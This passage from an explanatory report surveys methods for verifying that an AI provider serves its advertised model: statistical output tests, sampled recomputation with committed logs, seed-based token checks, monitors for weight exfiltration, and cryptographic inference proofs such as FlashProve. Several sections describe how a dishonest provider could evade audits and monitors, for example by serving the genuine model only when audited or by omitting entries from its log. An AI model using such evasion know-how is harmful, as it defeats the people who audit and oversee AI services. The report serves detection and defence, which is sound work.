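*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way around this trade-off. Changing the settings makes all of a provider's answers somewhat more or less typical of the advertised model, whereas swapping in another model's answers for a tenth of them leaves most unchanged and makes a few very untypical. The test therefore adjusts for any change that affects the whole batch, then counts the answers that still stand out.

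It measures how typical an answer is by its surprisal. The surprisal of a token is −log p, where p is the probability that the advertised model gave to that token, so improbable tokens have high surprisal. The verifier runs the advertised model over the provider's answer and records three numbers at each token: the actual surprisal s, the surprisal H that the model would produce on average at that point, and the variance σ² of that surprisal. The standardised score of the whole answer is

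z = S / √V, where S = Σ(s − H) and V = Σσ²

S is how much more surprising the answer was than expected, and √V is the typical size of such a difference when the model itself wrote the answer. Suppose an answer has 25 tokens, each with an expected surprisal of 1 and a variance of 1. The expected total is 25, give or take 5. If the actual total is 43, then S = 18 and z = S/√V = 18/5 = 3.6. If scores for the model's own answers follow a bell curve, only about one in 740 will be above 3.

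The values of H and σ² depend on the temperature, which the verifier doesn't know. The verifier therefore tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and picks the one at which the batch's z-scores add up to nearly zero. A few foreign answers change this estimate only slightly. In one setting, swapping 10% of the answers changed the estimated temperature from 0.50 to 0.57. Without this step, the test's power dropped to zero in three of the four settings Mei and colleagues studied.

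Finally, the test counts the answers with z above 3. To decide how many are too many, the verifier runs the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups that vary in temperature, repetition penalty, system prompt and precision. For each set-up, the verifier finds the count that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time, then uses the largest of these counts as the threshold. For a batch of 200 answers, the thresholds ranged from 5 to 8.

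### One audit in numbers

Suppose a provider advertises Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B but answers 10% of requests with a cheaper model. If an auditor sends 200 requests, the cheaper model will answer about 20 of them, usually between 12 and 28. The test flags the provider if more than five answers score above 3.

If their scores follow a bell curve, the 180 or so genuine answers add only about 0.2 high scores on average, so the outcome depends on how many foreign answers score above 3. If half of them do, the auditor can expect about ten high scores, and the test flags the provider about 95% of the time. If only a quarter do, the auditor can expect just over five, and the test flags the provider about 43% of the time.

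Mei and colleagues measured the power using answers from real services. The results below are for 200 requests and 10% substitution, with Qwen3.8-27B as the advertised model in every case.

| Model that replaced it | Power, answers up to 30 tokens | Power, answers up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
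| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sibling with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

Across 26 ordinary honest endpoints, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics chip.

The false-alarm rate matters a lot when few providers cheat. Suppose one provider in 20 cheats, and the test catches 69% of the cheaters. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, only about 42% of the providers it flags will be cheating. If the rate is 0.2%, the highest that Mei and colleagues observed among honest Qwen endpoints giving longer answers, about 95% of them will be.

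### The dispute over the older tests

When Mei and colleagues gave the two older tests the same list of legitimate set-ups and the same way of choosing a threshold, both had zero power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests. This is compatible with the earlier results because the studies measured different things. Zhu and colleagues kept the two models' settings the same and counted a compressed model as a substitute, while Mei and colleagues allowed the settings to vary and counted some compressed versions as honest.

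The team that built the new test also adapted the older ones, which weakens the comparison. The older tests may also do worse because their threshold has to cover the most unusual honest provider on the list. Mei and colleagues reran Gao and colleagues' test in a form closer to the original, with ten answers per prompt and a shorter list of set-ups. It still had zero power against both substitutes they tried, even when these supplied a quarter of the answers. Using different models, Wang and colleagues found 10 false alarms in 15 trials, which also suggests that the older tests can be unreliable. A verifier who doesn't know the provider's settings should therefore be wary of a flag from either older test.

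A statistical test can't settle whether a compressed model counts as the advertised one. A customer who paid for full precision has reason to complain about a 4-bit version, while another may not care as long as the answers are good. The contract or audit report needs to list the permitted set-ups before anyone runs a test, because the test's threshold depends on that list.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes another test meant to ignore honest changes to settings. The test flagged a small temperature change 8% of the time and a different underlying model 78% of the time.

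### Where the newer test fails

*API-TAIL* fails worst in the last row of the table, on Qwen3.6-27B, which is the release just before the advertised model and the same size. When the answers came from its developer's platform, at default settings and up to 400 tokens long, the test's power never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests or with a quarter of the answers swapped. The test did much better when another company hosted the same release, so the host's settings can matter as much as the choice of model.

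This gap is a problem because an old release is a natural substitute. It may already be installed on the provider's machines, and few customers would notice the difference.

The test also raises false alarms for set-ups that aren't on its list. One Qwen provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. It flagged some 4-bit Gemma endpoints in about a third of audits with longer answers. When the researchers removed repetition penalties from the list, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27% in one setting. A verifier can add a set-up to the list once someone notices it, but can't know that the list is complete.

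### Where the reference comes from

All these tests need a trustworthy source of answers from the advertised model. Anyone can download the weights of models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. For a model whose weights are secret, the best available reference is the developer's own service, which is enough for checking a reseller. *KBF* (2026), for example, uses the official service to find questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, then sends them to the reseller. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

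But the official service is no use as a reference when the developer is under suspicion. If a company quietly replaces its own model, the official answers change too, so comparing against them will find nothing wrong. The hospital in the earlier example is in this position.

Gao and colleagues point out that the reference sample can come from the same service at an earlier date. An auditor who saves a few thousand answers during the evaluation can later compare them with new ones. The comparison can show that something has changed since the audit, although new server software or a new system prompt could be the cause. It can't show that the auditor had access to the right model in the first place.

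### Agents that choose tools

AI systems increasingly act as agents, using other software to carry out tasks. An agent asked to schedule a meeting might send a command to a calendar program and return no text, which leaves the tests above with nothing to compare.

Wang and colleagues give the model a task and several tools that would do it equally well, such as three calendar programs with different names, and record which one it chooses. Models consistently prefer some of these tools to others, apparently because of how their developers trained them. If the advertised model picks the three tools 70%, 20% and 10% of the time and the provider's model picks them 40%, 50% and 10%, the squared differences add up to 0.3² + 0.3² + 0² = 0.18. The test adds up these squared differences over 20 tasks, with 50 attempts at each, and uses random shuffling to decide whether the total is larger than chance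 would produce.

The test distinguished all 630 pairs of models drawn from a set of 36. It also told apart nine OpenAI models whose weights are secret, and detected no difference between those nine on OpenAI's own service and on OpenRouter, so a reseller's model can be indistinguishable from the original. In 15 trials with hidden system prompts, it raised one false alarm, compared with 10 and 8 for the older tests. This is much better, but the trials were few and covered only five models, and the true rate could be as high as about 30%.

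The test's main weakness is partial substitution. In two trials, Wang and colleagues had a smaller OpenAI model answer some of the requests meant for a larger one. When half the answers were genuine, the test missed both substitutions, even with 1,000 requests per audit. It compares averages across all the answers, so genuine answers bring the result closer to what the verifier expects. *API-TAIL* can detect much lower rates of substitution because it checks each answer separately, but the verifier needs the model's weights to use it.

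### A provider that recognises the audit

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, concluded that software-only methods of detecting substitution are "fundamentally unreliable". They found that tests on text need many requests and miss subtle substitutions. The probabilities that some services report behind each answer would be more informative, but they vary slightly from run to run even when the model stays the same. Newer tests are much cheaper and catch most swaps between clearly different models, but a more basic difficulty remains.

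A dishonest provider might use the genuine model only when it is being audited. If it answers all of the auditor's requests with that model, the auditor receives the same kind of answers an honest provider would send. A test that flags honest providers 5% of the time will then flag this provider 5% of the time too. Asking more questions or using a better statistic doesn't help, because the answers contain no information about what other customers receive. *Trust from afar* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, states that no statistical test on its own can rule out such switching.

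The verifier can still make switching harder. In experiments with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, *Trust from afar* found that the choice of questions mattered more for detection than how someone had altered the model. A system that switched models for one recognisable type of question passed a test of only that type, but a single mixed set of questions exposed it. Questions that resemble ordinary use, as in the tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Mei and colleagues, are harder for the provider to recognise. The verifier can also send them from ordinary customer accounts.

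New questions help for the same reason fresh data helps in evaluations. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's choice of tools on 48 tasks. The small model passed the test on those tasks but failed on 12 others it hadn't seen. They recommend that auditors keep some tasks private and replace them regularly.

Even if the provider can't recognise an auditor's questions, they only sample its behaviour. If the provider randomly replaces one answer in a thousand with another model's, an auditor who sends 200 requests has an 82% chance of receiving none of the replacements. If it replaces answers only for certain customers, the auditor may never receive one. Customers can reduce this risk by testing the answers they get in normal use. *API-TAIL* makes this possible because it works on ordinary questions and needs only one answer to each. Customers of a model with secret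 weights can't do this, since they have nothing to score the answers with.

To rule out switching, the verifier needs evidence attached to every answer, including answers to questions no auditor asked. *Trust from afar* proposes a zero-knowledge proof that binds each answer to a committed model, and Cai and colleagues favour attestation by trusted hardware. Both methods need the provider to take part, whereas a verifier can send outside queries without permission.

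## Can recomputing a sample of the work expose a false report?

Rerunning a random sample of a provider's work can expose a false report, as long as the report covers all the work and someone trustworthy has a copy of the model. Unlike outside queries, recomputation can test answers that went to ordinary customers, and the provider doesn't know in advance which ones the auditor will pick.

### How the check works

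Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed such a system for AI companies that don't fully trust their own servers. A hacker who took over a server could smuggle out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary-looking answers, and rerunning some of the answers could reveal the tampering. The same check works when the company itself is under suspicion, if the company also commits to its records:

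1. For each request, the controller logs the input, the output, the exact versions of the model and software, and the random seed. A seed is a number that starts a random-number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed.
2. The controller publishes a commitment to the log, so that it can't rewrite entries later.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, and the controller reveals them.
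4. A trusted machine runs the model on each chosen input with the logged seed, and compares the result with the logged output.

If the controller knew the verifier's choice before committing, it could correct those entries and leave the others false.

The controller can commit to millions of entries by publishing a single short hash. It hashes every entry, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. To reveal one entry out of a million, the controller shows the entry and about 20 other hashes, which the verifier can use to recompute the published hash. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree.

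Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it. A model writes one token at a time, but the verifier already has the whole answer and can get the model's predictions at every position by feeding it through in one pass. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) estimate in *DiFR* that this is often three to five times as efficient as generating the answer again. Using the original answer also stops small differences from growing. If the verifier instead had the model write a new answer, and it wrote "Thursday" where the original had "tomorrow", the rest of the two answers might have little in common.

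### How many entries to check

Suppose a fraction ρ of the log entries are false. A randomly chosen entry is genuine with probability 1 − ρ, so n independently chosen entries are all genuine with probability (1 − ρ)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore

1 − (1 − ρ)<sup>n</sup>

If 1% of the entries are false, 300 checks find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. This is true whether the log has a million entries or a billion. If 0.1% are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same 95% chance.

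Sampling works well for catching a provider that routinely uses a cheaper model to save money, but it is likely to miss a rare lie, even an important one. If one entry in a log of a million is false, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it.

False alarms also add up over repeated checks, so the verifier needs either a very low false-alarm rate per check or a way to pool evidence from many entries before accusing anyone. Rinberg and colleagues calculate how much traffic to sample to collect 1,000 bad messages instead of one. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day in two-kilobyte messages sends 500 million messages a day. If 1% are bad, the verifier needs to check roughly 100,000 messages, or 0.02% of the day's traffic.

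### Why honest reruns differ

An honest rerun may not match the original exactly, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

AI chips add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is processing together. Some models also contain many specialised parts, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. When an expert is busy, other users' requests can affect where a token goes. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model, with random word choice switched off, answered the same question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers.

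One solution is software that always adds numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, has shown that this can remove much of the variation on a given type of chip. The verifier can then check whether the two results are identical. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents software that gives identical results on different types of chip. The software made large matrix multiplications up to 30% slower and a small Llama model about 60% slower. A provider with thin margins may not accept that slowdown, so other methods tolerate small differences.

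### Comparing internal activations

While a model processes text, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. A provider could log these for the verifier to compare with its own recomputed values, but they take up a lot of space. Logging an ordinary hash of them instead would not work, because the slightest rounding difference would change the hash completely.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduces a hash that tolerates rounding. It uses only the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer, because rounding affects large numbers less than small ones. The provider encodes these activations as the coefficients of a polynomial and stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, instead of the 262 kilobytes needed for the full activations. The verifier recomputes the activations and accepts the answer if they are close enough to the stored ones.

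In tests with 2,000 prompts, the method accepted every answer from the right model and rejected every answer from three other models. It also rejected every answer when the provider had added a hidden instruction, such as to always praise tacos. Changing the type of chip caused no false alarms. The method detected providers that used 16-bit numbers when they had promised 32-bit ones. It did not detect providers that used 32-bit numbers when they had promised 16-bit ones, but this is harmless because the customer gets more precision than promised.

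These results are encouraging but don't establish how often false alarms would occur in large-scale use. No false alarms in 2,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%, and at that rate an honest provider would have a 36% chance of being flagged at least once in 300 checks. Ong and colleagues also chose their thresholds after seeing the errors in their own experiments, so the method might do somewhat worse on fresh data. They found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a model.

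The hash also can't show which model wrote the text. A provider could write an answer with a cheaper model, then run the advertised model over the finished text to get the right activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider would have no incentive to do this, because it would still have to run the expensive model. But they estimate that a single pass over finished text is several times as efficient as writing it, so the provider could still save money.

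### Comparing tokens with the same seed

To check who wrote the text, the verifier can recreate the model's random choices. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score. In one common method, the software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier who knows the random seed can generate the same noise, so an honest provider has almost no freedom in what it writes. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of an honest provider's tokens exactly matched the verifier's.

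When a token doesn't match, their test measures how far it was from winning:

δ = max<sub>i</sub>(ℓ<sub>i</sub> + T g<sub>i</sub>) − (ℓ<sub>t</sub> + T g<sub>t</sub>)

Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the model's score for token i, g<sub>i</sub> is the noise, T is the temperature and t is the token in the log. Suppose the verifier's highest total is 5.30, for "Tuesday". If the log has "Monday", with a total of 5.28, δ is 0.02 and rounding could easily explain the difference. If the log has "Friday", with a total of 2.10, δ is 3.20 and rounding is unlikely to explain it. The test caps very large values of δ and averages over many tokens.

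The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of three models to check. The scores measure how well the test separates honest batches of tokens from altered ones when the false-alarm rate stays below 1%. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit model | 8-bit working memory | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
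| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The test missed the temperature change because the verifier had to accept results from two types of chip as honest, and switching between the two altered the results more than the temperature change did. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, the test detected even this change within a few thousand tokens. The test can also detect 8-bit versions of a model within a few thousand tokens, which Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test could not do reliably.

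Knowing the seed also makes cheating harder to disguise. In one experiment, researchers adjusted a compressed model's temperature until its answers looked as probable, on average, as the real model's. A test that didn't use the seed then failed to detect the compressed model, but the seed-based test still detected it.

With the temperature set to zero, the model picks the token with the highest score, so the verifier doesn't need a seed or a log. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services running Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025. Groq's answers closely matched the original model. Answers from Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but both services used an older request format, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could defeat this version of the test by serving the real model only when the temperature is zero.

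### False alarms over a long period

Seed comparison leaves a hacker very little room to hide stolen weights. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that their version would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days. But they give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one part of the paper and 0.01% in another. This rate is per token, so an honest 500-token answer would trigger up to five false alarms on average at the higher rate, and one in every 20 answers would trigger a false alarm at the lower rate.

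A company that checks its servers continuously needs to combine this evidence without eventually accusing an honest server. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that pools the mismatches in whole answers. If its assumptions about variation in honest servers' outputs hold, the probability that it ever raises a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however long it runs. In trials on four models, the test detected every attacker who ignored the seed and some who accounted for it.

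### Checking part of a computation

All these methods need a trusted machine that can run the whole model. Anchuri and colleagues propose a cheaper check in which the verifier needs only a commitment to the weights. The provider runs the model and commits to its activations with a Merkle tree. The verifier then picks a random path through the network, from one neuron in the output back to the input, and the provider reveals the numbers needed to check each neuron on the path:

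a<sub>j</sub> = φ(Σ w<sub>ij</sub> a<sub>i</sub>)

The activation a<sub>j</sub> should equal a fixed function φ applied to the weighted sum of the activations that feed into it. If the provider ran a different model, that model's activations generally won't satisfy this equation with the committed weights.

For Llama-2-7B, the provider needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations, while zkLLM, a system that produces a full cryptographic proof, took 388 seconds on the same machine. The commitment-based proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and it reveals some of the weights.

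It also gives a much weaker guarantee. Anchuri and colleagues could distinguish the basic and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, and their attempts to forge activations failed on all of about 3.5 million paths. But these experiments cover only the forgeries they tried. A provider that confined the inconsistency to one neuron in a layer of 4,096 would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of being caught by a single path, so the verifier would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of catching it. The researchers describe protection against every possible forgery as an open problem for language models.

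### Two providers and a referee

A client who can't run the model can instead pay two providers to do the same work. If their results differ, at least one is wrong, and a referee with little computing power can find out which. Cryptographers call this refereed delegation.

Arun and colleagues apply this method to training as well as inference. Suppose two providers carry out the same training run of 8,000 steps and end up with different models. Each sends the referee 20 hashes of its model, one for every 400 steps. If the hashes first differ at step 2,400, the providers rerun steps 2,001 to 2,400 and send a hash for every 20 steps. They then rerun the 20 steps leading up to the first mismatch and send a hash for each one. Once the referee knows the first step where they disagree, the providers send hashes for each operation within it. The referee finds the first operation where both started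 with the same numbers but got different results, and redoes only that operation. With 20 hashes per round, the providers repeat less than 6% of the training.

This guarantees the right result if at least one provider is honest. If both report the same false result, no dispute arises and the client accepts it. The client also pays for the work at least twice, though this is still far cheaper than a full cryptographic proof.

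Rounding differences could make two honest providers disagree at the first operation, so Arun and colleagues require software that gives identical results on every chip. *TAO* (2025) describes an alternative in which the referee ignores differences within the normal range for each operation and investigates only larger ones.

### Hiding questions with known answers

The verifier can also avoid rerunning the work by mixing in a few tokens for which it already knows the correct result. This works only if the provider can't recognise these tokens. Some privacy techniques can hide them by letting a provider run a model on a prompt it can't read. For example, the prompt can be split between two servers so that neither can read it alone.

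Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, add three secret check tokens at random positions in the prompt. A trusted party has already calculated the model's outputs for these tokens, which don't affect the rest of the answer. In tests, outputs from the unmodified model differed from the precalculated ones by at most 11 on the researchers' scale. Training the model for one extra step produced a difference of at least 471, and 8-bit compression at least 3,499. A threshold of 15 to 20 therefore separated the unmodified model's outputs from those of the altered versions.

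The provider could still skip part of the real prompt without skipping a check token. If it skips one token at random from a 100-token prompt with three check tokens added, it passes 97% of the time. To prevent this, a second version adds a secret signal to every token and checks that the signal is still detectable in the output. The detector is right about 99% of the time for each token. But if its errors are independent and the verifier requires every token to pass, an honest provider would fail on 72% of 128-token prompts. The verifier would have to allow some errors, which would make it easier for a dishonest provider to skip tokens undetected.

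The method is slow, though faster than cryptographic proofs. Generating 100 tokens with Llama-2-7B took 38 minutes, compared with about 10 hours for zkLLM. The method makes most sense for customers who are already paying for privacy. It also requires public weights, and when two servers share the work, they must not collude.

### Who holds the weights and who writes the log

The hospital in the earlier example has no access to the company's weights, so it would need a third party that both sides trust, such as the auditor, to run the checks on an isolated machine. This would create another copy of the weights that thieves could target. The auditor would also need to confirm that the copy matches the commitment the company made on the day of the audit. Otherwise, the company could supply the substitute model for the checks as well.

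A company that picks its own seeds could try many and keep whichever answer it prefers, and that answer would still pass the check. The customer can prevent this by supplying the seed.

The most serious weakness is that the verifier can sample only what is in the log. Suppose a company answers a million requests with the advertised model and another 100,000 with a cheaper one, and logs only the first million. Every entry is genuine, so ρ is zero and the verifier will find nothing wrong, however many entries it checks. Rinberg and colleagues assume that a trusted system records everything that leaves the servers. That assumption is reasonable for a company guarding against hackers, but a company under suspicion may control the recording system itself.

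Customers can close part of this gap by asking the company to show that the answers they received are in the committed log. If the hospital's answer is missing or different, the hospital has caught the company in a false report without rerunning anything. This check can't detect work that no customer sees, such as a secret training run. The verifier would have to find that work by other means.

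## Can a cryptographic proof replace trust in the provider?

A cryptographic proof can replace trust in the provider only for the claim that a particular set of weights, run on a particular input, gives a particular output. Rerunning the model can also verify this claim, but only if someone trustworthy has a copy of the weights. With a proof, the provider keeps the weights secret and does the extra computation, and the customer checks the proof on an ordinary computer.

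The extra work used to be far too slow for large models. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters. Systems of this kind work in five steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, once per model.
2. It rewrites the network as arithmetic on whole numbers.
3. It runs this version on the customer's input and records the intermediate values.
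4. It produces a proof that the committed weights and the input lead to the output.
5. The customer's computer checks the proof against the input, the output and the commitment.

The second step is necessary because rounding makes ordinary inference vary slightly from run to run, and a proof needs each calculation to have exactly one right result. For example, a weight of 0.37 might become 37, with a division by 100 later. Some functions are awkward to express in additions and multiplications, so the provider uses a table of precomputed inputs and outputs and proves that every pair it used is in the table. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that makes about 108 billion such lookups to prove the computation for one text of 4,096 tokens.

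Proof systems also replace each number with its remainder after division by a large prime. This keeps the numbers small, but it could let a provider cheat. If the prime were 101, then 60 + 50 would leave a remainder of 9, and a provider could claim that the total was 9. Solberg's prime is about two billion, and his system keeps every total too small for this to happen.

### A random check on a matrix product

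Language models spend most of their computing power on multiplying matrices, and checking a product is much easier than calculating it. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The provider claims that their product, C, has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The customer picks two random numbers, r = (2, 3), and tests whether A(Br) equals Cr:

Br = (5×2 + 6×3, 7×2 + 8×3) = (28, 38)

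A(Br) = (1×28 + 2×38, 3×28 + 4×38) = (104, 236)

Cr = (19×2 + 22×3, 43×2 + 50×3) = (104, 236)

The results match. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 239, and the customer would have caught the error.

The provider must not know r in advance. If it did, it could change the bottom row of C to (46, 48) and still pass, because 46×2 + 48×3 is also 236. But if the customer picks r after the provider has fixed C, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, where p is the number of values that each random number can take. When p is a prime close to 2<sup>64</sup>, as in FlashProve, that is about one in 18 quintillion.

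For matrices this small, the check takes more work than the multiplication. But multiplying two n × n matrices the usual way takes n³ multiplications, while the check takes only 3n². When n is 4,096, that is 69 billion multiplications compared with 50 million.

### From one product to a whole network

To run this check, the customer still needs the matrices, and one of them contains the secret weights. A method called sumcheck removes that requirement by reducing a long sum to a single multiplication.

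The bottom-left entry of C is 3×5 + 4×7 = 43. Suppose 3 and 4 are weights, and 5 and 7 come from the layer below. The provider draws a straight line through each pair. The line a(x) = 3 + x equals 3 when x is 0 and 4 when x is 1, and b(x) = 5 + 2x equals 5 and 7 at the same points. Their product is

g(x) = (3 + x)(5 + 2x) = 15 + 11x + 2x²

The provider sends g to the customer, who checks that g(0) + g(1) = 15 + 28 = 43. The customer then picks a random x, such as 10, and calculates g(10) = 325. The provider now has to show only that a(10) × b(10) = 325, which is true because 13 × 25 = 325.

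If the provider had claimed a total of 44, it would have had to send a different curve. Two different curves of this type meet at no more than two points, so at a random x the false curve almost certainly gives the wrong number. To hide this, the provider would have to lie about a(10) or b(10). It can't lie about a(10), because it has committed to the weights. The commitment lets it prove a weighted combination of them, here −9×3 + 10×4 = 13, without revealing each one. For longer sums, each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds.

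A proof for a whole network works backwards from the output. Sumcheck turns a claim about one layer's results into a claim about a single value calculated from the layer below, and the provider repeats this until it reaches the input, which the customer already knows. Shahabi argues in *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* that this layered method suits deep networks better than earlier proof systems, which handled their depth poorly. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports that FlashProve runs about 2,000 sumchecks for each inference.

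The customer doesn't have to be online to pick the random numbers. The provider gets each one by hashing everything it has sent so far, and it can't know the hash before fixing those messages. A dishonest provider could still try many variations of the messages in the hope of a lucky number, so the chance of success per attempt has to be extremely small. Solberg puts it at about 2<sup>−103</sup> for his system, or one in 10<sup>31</sup>.

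Each proof reveals a little about the weights unless the system hides that information. In the example, the customer learns that a(10) is 13, and enough facts like this would reveal the weights. Solberg's system doesn't hide these facts, and he estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model. He therefore recommends the system for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve masks the weights with random numbers, which makes its proofs zero-knowledge.

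### FlashProve in numbers

Anthropic researchers built FlashProve with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect secret model substitution by a routing service or tampering by an attacker. The researchers tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, but the proving work depends mainly on the roughly 16 billion it uses for each token.

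Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. After that, the provider needs a new commitment and would have to convince customers that the weights are still the same. A single H100 chip proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference across the test runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

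The provider reaches 110 tokens per second only by proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports about 17 tokens per second for a single request, so a customer whose request is proved alone would still wait about a minute for the proof. This delay is acceptable for an audit, but a hospital that needs an answer immediately would have to act on the answer before the proof arrived.

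The limit of 1,024 tokens per request is more restrictive, because it has to cover the question, any documents and the answer. Longer texts also take more work per token to prove. A language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons quadruples when the text doubles in length. Solberg's system took 253 seconds to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens each, and 398 seconds to prove one text of 16,384 tokens, the same total length.

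### What one proof covers

The speed of 110 tokens per second counts the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, so it doesn't show that the system can keep up with a chatbot. Solberg, who built his competing system at MoonMath.ai, explains that by default a FlashProve proof covers only one output token. It shows that this token is the model's most probable continuation of the preceding text.

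One H100 produces 24 proofs every 223 seconds, so it confirms an output token about every nine seconds. Proving a 500-token answer one token at a time would take about 77 minutes and produce more than nine gigabytes of proofs. An optional setting in FlashProve checks every token of a stored reply, but it applies a looser standard than requiring each token to be the most probable one.

According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that chatbots usually make when they write. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes FlashProve's coverage slightly differently, as greedy or fixed-seed decoding, which would include random choices that anyone with the seed can repeat. Solberg also notes that FlashProve accepts a reply as valid even if the provider has cut it short.

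Other systems cover more of the reply. DeepProve, also from 2026, is designed to verify every token a model generates in response to a prompt. A proof from Solberg's system covers all the generated tokens, the stopping rule, and random choices made with a seed that the provider can't pick freely.

### The served model and the proved model

FlashProve proves the computation of a whole-number version of Maverick, based on weights that a third party had compressed to 4 bits. Companies normally serve models with different arithmetic, so the served model's predictions sometimes differ from those of the proven version. FlashProve's version and the 16-bit model had different most-probable tokens at 6.8% of positions in one collection of text and 9.4% in another. The rate was 13.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model that Solberg tested.

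These differences don't necessarily make the whole-number version worse. On two other models, Solberg's version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. But the differences can cause an honest company to fail verification. If the company serves the 16-bit model and the two versions disagree at 7% of positions, a strict check of every token would pass only about one 100-token answer in 1,400, assuming the disagreements are independent.

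Song considers this mismatch a more fundamental problem than the cost. An honest provider would sometimes be unable to produce a proof. These failures would depend on the model's hidden calculations, so they could also leak information about those calculations. The provider can avoid this by serving the whole-number version to customers. Solberg wrote software that does this, but it took 1.86 seconds for a job that standard 8-bit software finished in about 1.1 seconds.

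Song, an independent researcher, proposes a system called FlashProve-Next that leaves the served model unchanged. Despite its name, it is his own project, not Anthropic's. The provider records the ordinary calculation, commits to the record, and then proves that randomly chosen pieces of it are correct to within normal rounding error. In about 1.8 million pieces of honest calculation from five models, the rounding limits never caused a false alarm. In a separate test on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the system accepted an honest proof and rejected all 13 dishonest ones.

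This flexibility weakens the guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song argues that realistic ways to save money, such as using a smaller model or compressing all the weights, would affect more than half. Lowering the limit to 10% would make the proof require about 6.6 times as much computation. Even at the default settings and with the small model, the proof took about 570 seconds for a reply the model had produced in 5.5 seconds.

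### How far the cost has fallen

The first proofs of inference were for very small models. Song reports that one system took about an hour, on a machine with 128 virtual processors, to prove inference for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM did so for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model in 803 seconds. Solberg compares zkLLM with newer systems by dividing the proving time by the number of tokens and the number of parameters used for each token. The last column of the table gives the result per billion parameters and thousand tokens.

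| System | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Chip | Hides the weights | Proving time | Time per billion parameters and thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 | Yes | 803 s | 30.2 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | 16.2 billion | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | Yes | 223 s | 0.56 s |
| Sable (2026), Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | No | 92.5 s | 0.69 s |
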